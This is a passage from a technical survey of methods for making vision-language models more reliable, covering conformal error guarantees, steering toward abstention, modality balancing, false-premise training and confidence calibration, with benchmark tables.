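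These 5% and 18% figures describe one set of claims and do not guarantee anything about new ones. Conformal methods provide a guarantee by using examples with known answers to set a threshold that limits errors on new inputs. Xu and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which the examples give strong enough evidence that the error rate is below the limit. If none of n asserted claims is wrong, the error rate is below 1 − 0.1^(1/n) with 90% confidence, so certifying a limit of 5% takes 45 asserted claims without an error. Testing 17 thresholds raises this number to 101, to allow for the chance that one of them passes by luck.

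When a claim's score is neither clearly high nor clearly low, the system examines five enlarged parts of the image and keeps the highest score. The table shows the share of claims the model could assert:

| Limit on false claims | No second look | Second look, new threshold | Second look, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 80% |

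The error rate in the last column exceeded the limit in all 300 random trials, although that column looks best. The error rate never exceeded the limit in the other two columns. Choosing the highest of several scores also raises the scores of false claims, so a threshold fitted to scores from single looks is too low. The system has to fit the threshold to the scores it will use.

A second look therefore helps at limits of 10% and 20%, and takes about two extra runs of the model per claim on average. At 5% it makes things worse, because the method has to choose among more settings and needs more evidence to certify any of them. A second look also helped with claims from the model's own image descriptions, 20.6% of which were false. With a limit of 10%, the model could assert 34% of these claims after a second look and 24% without one.

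The best image to compare with the original depends on the claim being checked. A black image does little to help check whether a cup is left of a plate, because the original shows both objects whether or not the claim is true. Using a mirror image instead, which reverses left and right, raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning images upside down to test "above" and "below" did not work, probably because such images are too unusual for the model.

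To check claims about short videos, Chen and colleagues' method gathers evidence from frames, speech and web searches until a model judges it sufficient. If the model never does, the method answers "insufficient". With Claude Sonnet 4, the method was about as accurate as using all the evidence, but needed 4.5 pieces on average instead of 27.7. It recognized nearly twice as many cases of insufficient evidence as the same search did when forced to give a verdict. Its accuracy was still modest, at 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and nothing guarantees that the model judges sufficiency correctly.

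### Sets of possible answers

Moayedikia's system, described earlier, also uses a conformal method, conformal prediction, to produce its sets of possible answers. In the basic version, with a target of 90%, the developer takes 100 examples with known answers and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. The threshold is the 91st-lowest score. If it is 0.8, the set for a new input includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

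The guarantee assumes that the new input and the examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as if they all came from the same source. A missing modality breaks this assumption. Moayedikia tested it on AVMNIST, which pairs pictures of digits with recordings of someone saying them. With one threshold for all inputs, the sets contained the right digit 89.3% of the time when both modalities were present, but only 66.7% when one was missing. Using a separate threshold for each combination of modalities raised the 66.7% to 88.9%.

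The drawback was larger sets, which contained 5.65 of the ten digits on average, compared with 1.79 for the single threshold. Each combination of modalities also needs about 100 examples with known answers for a stable threshold. Five modalities have 31 combinations, so a developer would need about 3,100 examples.

The 90% applies to all sets together, so a model that answers only when the set contains exactly one answer, and otherwise abstains or asks for the missing input, can be wrong in more than 10% of its answers. On UR-FUNNY, where the model decides whether a talk excerpt is humorous, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time and had an average size of 1.72. If no set was empty, 72% of them contained both possible answers and so could not be wrong. All the errors then fell on the remaining 28%, and only about 65% of the single answers were right. Developers who use set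 size to decide when a model abstains therefore need to measure the error rate of its single answers separately, as Xu and colleagues do for asserted claims.

### Steering a model toward abstention

Instead of filtering finished answers, developers can change the model's internal activity before it answers. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They looked for features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly abstained and for others that were more active when it correctly answered. They then added the first kind to the model's activity and subtracted the second:

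new activity = old activity + g × α × (abstention features − answering features)

Here α sets the strength, and g, which is between 0 and 1, grows when abstention features are already active. Three features of each kind were enough, and the model needed no retraining.

The results on UNK-VQA, a test with answerable and unanswerable questions about images, show the trade-off:

| Method | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: abstained |
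|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Threshold on the model's rating of its own answer | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Dr. No was slightly better than the threshold on both counts. The prompt made the model refuse almost everything.

On a second benchmark, steering's advantage over thresholds depended on why a question had no answer. Each unanswerable question came with an answerable version, and the model had to handle both correctly. When the question did not fit the image, steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%, more than any threshold did. When the right option was missing from the list, steering reached only 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for the best threshold. Hasanov and colleagues looked for the features mainly in examples where the question and the image did not match, and conclude that no single internal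 signal governs abstention.

Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. On UNK-VQA, it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 6 percentage points and reduced wrong answers on unanswerable ones by 17 points. If half of a system's questions are unanswerable, steering is worthwhile when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a third of the benefit from a right one. If only one in ten is unanswerable, the system loses 5.4 right answers per 100 questions to prevent 1.7 wrong ones, so the harm must be more than about three times the benefit. Both thresholds assume that the lost right answers become abstentions and that the number of wrong answers to answerable questions stays the same.

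## Changing how models weigh evidence and report confidence

Suppose a model answers "parrot" with 95% confidence when the picture clearly shows an eagle. Developers can try to make the model use the evidence it neglects, so that it answers "eagle". They can also try to make its confidence reflect the evidence, so that it may still answer "parrot" but with low confidence. The first change may leave the model just as confident in its remaining mistakes, and the second may not reduce the number of mistakes.

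### Balancing the modalities in training

The oldest of these methods aims at the use of evidence. In a multimodal classifier, the modality that the network learns fastest can keep it from learning the other. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, slow the faster modality down. For a classifier that uses sound and images, they compare how much probability each modality contributes to the right answers. If the ratio ρ of sound to images is above 1, they multiply the training updates of the sound encoder by

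1 − tanh(α × ρ)

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 2, the factor is 0.24, so the sound encoder learns at about a quarter of its normal speed. This leaves more errors from which the image encoder can learn. The method needs a separate contribution from each modality, which a vision-language model does not provide.

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that vision-language models recognized about 90% of contradictions within one modality, but sometimes as few as 3% of those between an image and a text. Ordinary training does not remove this imbalance, which Wu and colleagues trace to attention. A model turns raw attention scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the weights. Suppose a model scores every image token 2 points lower than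 an equally relevant text token. This has no effect when the input contains only images, but with one token of each kind, the text token gets 88% of the weight and the image token 12%.

Training on separate text and image tasks therefore does little to correct the gap. Wu and colleagues instead put a text task and an unrelated image task in the same training example and ask for both answers. In Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced the attention imbalance by 34% and doubled how often the model detected conflicts between image and text. It also raised scores on four other measures of visual reasoning and knowledge by 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Training on the same data in separate examples had little effect.

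None of the training examples contained a conflict, so the model did not simply learn to report conflicts. But noticing a contradiction is easier than resolving it, and Wu and colleagues chose questions that the model could not answer from its prior, so their results do not show whether the method would help with the pirate's eagle.

### Training on questions with false premises

A more direct approach is to train models on conflicts. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMMC, a set of 20,000 questions that assume something the image contradicts. For example, one asks for the color of the ball in a picture of a surfing dog, and the right response is to point out that there is no ball.

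They compared three remedies. The simplest was a prompt telling the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. The second was fine-tuning, which here means further training on 10,000 example answers. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes rewarded ones more likely. Another model awarded +1 for an answer that matched the reference and −1 for one that did not. The table shows how often the models accepted the false premise, in percent:

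| Model | No change | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84 | 85 | 52 | 30 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67 | 50 | 43 | 31 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41 | 60 | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48 | 37 | 32 | 20 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 71 | 70 | 70 | 57 |

Reinforcement learning worked best, with only 1,000 examples, but it was unstable. InstructBLIP's result varied by about 18 points between runs, and the model began to write long, repetitive answers. The prompt made Qwen2-VL-2B much worse.

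Every question in MMMC has a false premise, so a model that always denied the premise would score perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran nine ordinary tests as well. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores changed little on most of them, which suggests it had not learned to deny everything. InstructBLIP lost half its score on one test after fine-tuning and three quarters on two others after reinforcement learning.

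Zhang and colleagues measured how models use evidence but did not measure confidence. Their reward does not encourage better confidence reporting, because it scores a wrong answer the same whether it is hesitant or confident. The test questions also came from the same procedure as the training questions. LLaVA-NeXT improved on HallusionBench, a separate test, but that is limited evidence that the training helps with other kinds of conflict. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, training on conflicts only partly reduced one model's preference for a format.

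### Example images in the prompt

Some models can correct their prior without further training. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put solved examples before the question. A model that says a three-legged peacock has two legs might first see a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each labeled with the correct number of legs. Where possible, they used equal numbers of ordinary and altered examples and made all answers equally common, so the model could not gain by favoring a frequent answer.

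The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points:

| Task | 32B, altered | 32B, ordinary | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Color | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of traffic signs | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of two objects | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
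| All tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy on ordinary pictures should have risen as much, unless it was already near its maximum. Another experiment supports the view that the models could already read the evidence. Without giving any examples, Wang and colleagues blocked the image tokens that represented the animal's identity, such as "peacock". This raised Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%, a larger gain than from blocking random tokens.

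The examples did not make up for missing skills. When Wang and colleagues asked the model to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which it has no strong prior, the examples helped with some numbers and hurt with others. Smaller models also gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter version got 11.5 points worse with examples at judging the direction of objects in altered pictures.

The examples may work because they show that altered pictures are common in this test, which justifies a weaker prior. If so, the method will lower accuracy where such pictures are rare. For the largest model, accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered animals and fell by 6.3 on ordinary ones, so the method helps overall only if more than about 18% of the pictures are altered. Wang and colleagues took the examples from the same task as the question, so it is unclear whether examples of odd leg counts would help with odd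 colors. They measured accuracy but not confidence.

### Steering attention toward a trusted source

If developers know which source to trust, they can intervene in the model's attention heads. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B and three other models images and texts that conflicted, then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a run with only the image or only the text. Ten examples were enough to find the heads that shifted the answer toward the source of the replacement.

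They then selected the top 30 of more than 1,000 heads. In each, they raised the attention scores of the trusted source and lowered those of the other source by the same amount, up to 30 points. The maximum change shifts the difference between the scores by 60 points, which multiplies the ratio of the attention weights by about 10²⁶, so the strongest heads give almost no weight to the other source. The remaining heads can still attend to it.

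The table shows which answers Qwen3-VL-8B gave on three tests. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that followed the image and the second the percentage that followed the text:

| Test | No steering | Toward the image | Toward the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC² | 47 / 42 | 80 / 5 | 1 / 87 |
| CLASH | 67 / 28 | 81 / 7 | 2 / 97 |
| CorrelationQA | 20 / 51 | 47 / 10 | 5 / 59 |

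Telling the model which source to use was much less effective. On MC², the model followed the image 61% of the time when told to use it, and the text 65% of the time. The heads also work on conflicts from other datasets, even though the ten examples came from MC². Steering helped less on PhD, a hallucination test. Steering toward the image raised accuracy there from 64.4% to 70.2% when the accompanying text was misleading, and from 69.5% to 73.9% when it was irrelevant.

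Removing the distrusted source works slightly better in a pure conflict. On MC², the model gave the image's answer 85% of the time when it had only the image. But removing the text also loses its benefit when the two sources agree. Pan and colleagues therefore add a version that compares the model's image-only and text-only predictions and steers strongly only when they differ. The comparison correctly identified 83% of conflicts and 74% of cases without one, but it required two extra runs. When conflicts were rare, this version kept most of the benefit of having both sources.

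Steering addresses only how a model uses evidence, not how it reports confidence. Pan and colleagues did not measure confidence, and hiding one source from the most important attention heads could make the model less likely to express doubt when sources conflict.

### The cost of trusting the image more

The main objection to these methods is that a prior is often right. Weakening it can remove useful knowledge and make a model rely on a misleading image. In the earlier example of the blurred pirate photograph, parrot has a 98% probability of being correct, even though the image favors eagle 7 to 3. If a correction halves the prior's log-odds, the prior odds drop from 99:1 to about 10:1, and the probability of parrot falls to 81%. If the correction removes the prior entirely, the model answers "eagle" with 70% confidence and is wrong about 98% of the time. However, halving the prior's log-odds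 would be exactly right for a model that had given the prior twice its proper weight.

Steering a model toward the wrong source can make it much less accurate. Each CorrelationQA question describes something in words and adds a misleading picture. For example, one describes a tall African mammal with a long neck and a spotted coat but shows a zebra. The text always supports the right answer. Steering Qwen3-VL-8B toward the image cut its right answers from 51% to 10%, while steering it toward the text raised them only to 59%. The same intervention that corrects errors on one test therefore causes them on another, and because the method does not identify which source to trust, a person has to specify it.

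The loss on ordinary animals in Wang and colleagues' tests is a milder case of the same problem. The objection applies less to the method of Wu and colleagues, which improved conflict detection without telling the model to favor the image and also improved results on ordinary tests. Another way to avoid the loss is to leave the answer unchanged and lower the confidence when the evidence does not support it.

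### Pairs of clear and noisy images

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, train confidence to fall when the evidence gets worse. They took 1,936 questions with images and made a copy of each image with noise over its most important parts. The model answers with both versions. Its confidence C is not a percentage but a measure of how strongly the model prefers some tokens to others:

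C = average over the response of −(1/k) × Σ log p

The sum covers the k most likely tokens at each position. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.7. The reward for confidence is

α × tanh(β × (C − C′)) + C* if the answer is right, or − C* if it is wrong

where C′ is the confidence with the noisy image and C* is C after rescaling. The first part rewards a drop in confidence under noise. The second rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. A separate reward for right answers means that the training also affects the use of evidence.

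Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with images. The table shows how much C dropped for each kind of change to the image, along with the expected calibration error (ECE):

| Image | Drop, before training | Drop, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.646 | 0.622 |
| Noise | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.662 | 0.638 |
| Partly covered | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.662 | 0.651 |
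| Different viewpoint | −0.09 | 1.29 | 0.650 | 0.642 |
| Mosaic | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.654 | 0.631 |

Confidence became much more sensitive to the image, even for kinds of damage absent from training. Yet calibration hardly improved, and the AUROC on original images rose only from 0.548 to 0.594. The reward partly explains this, since it favors any drop in confidence under noise, even if the model can still read the image and answer correctly, and does not require confidence to match how often the model is right. The penalty of Ma and colleagues has a related weakness, since it only prevents confidence from rising when a modality is missing.

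The small improvement in ECE may come from higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates. Du and colleagues report that this training raised accuracy on MathVision from 23.0% to 26.4%, which by itself would lower an overconfident model's ECE by about as much. Their larger accuracy gains came from a second stage, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro votes on the model's answers and criticizes them.

### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

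A model can misread an image and then reason perfectly from its mistake. Xiao and colleagues therefore train models to state two confidence scores, v for what they see and r for their reasoning, and combine them with the harmonic mean:

confidence = 2 × v × r / (v + r)

If v is 0.2 and r is 1, the result is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. Confident reasoning can therefore only partly compensate for poor perception.

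Training r and v together is simple, because the combined score should be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Training v by itself is harder, because the questions come without labels that say whether the model saw the image correctly. Xiao and colleagues use a substitute:

visual certainty = log D − log H

D is how much hiding 80% of the image changes the probabilities of the words in the model's description. H is the entropy of those words, so visual certainty is high when the description depends on the image and the model has high confidence in its wording. Visual certainty is an imperfect guide to accuracy. On 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro labeled, it separated the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

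The table shows averages over 13 tests for Qwen3-VL-4B. The full method also penalizes uncertain words in the description more heavily when the answer is wrong:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Trained with one confidence score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, without visual certainty | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores, with visual certainty | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
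| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Splitting the score had almost no effect on its own. The benefit came from the measure of visual certainty, and it was larger for ranking than the ECE suggests. Much of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy. If the original model's calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 94%, and raising accuracy to 72.7% without changing confidence would have cut the ECE to about 0.21. Higher accuracy alone does not explain the better AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

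The improvement was also uneven. On CLEVR, AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.797, but ECE got slightly worse. On MMMU-Pro, ECE was still 0.335 after training.

Xiao and colleagues also tested directly whether confidence depends on the image. They removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, and compared average confidence:

| Version | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
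| Trained with one confidence score | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| Full method | 0.834 | 0.218 |

This is the clearest evidence that training can make stated confidence respond to missing visual evidence. It is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that models trained this way react only weakly to errors in their own descriptions and reasoning, because a model can detect that an image is missing and still fail to detect that it has misread an image it was given.

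Testing with missing images also resembles the training, which hid most of each image. Similarly, Du and colleagues trained on noisy images and tested on damaged ones. Neither study tested pictures like the pirate's eagle, where the evidence is clear but contradicts a strong prior. A model that has learned to lower its confidence when evidence is missing may not lower it there, because all the evidence is present.
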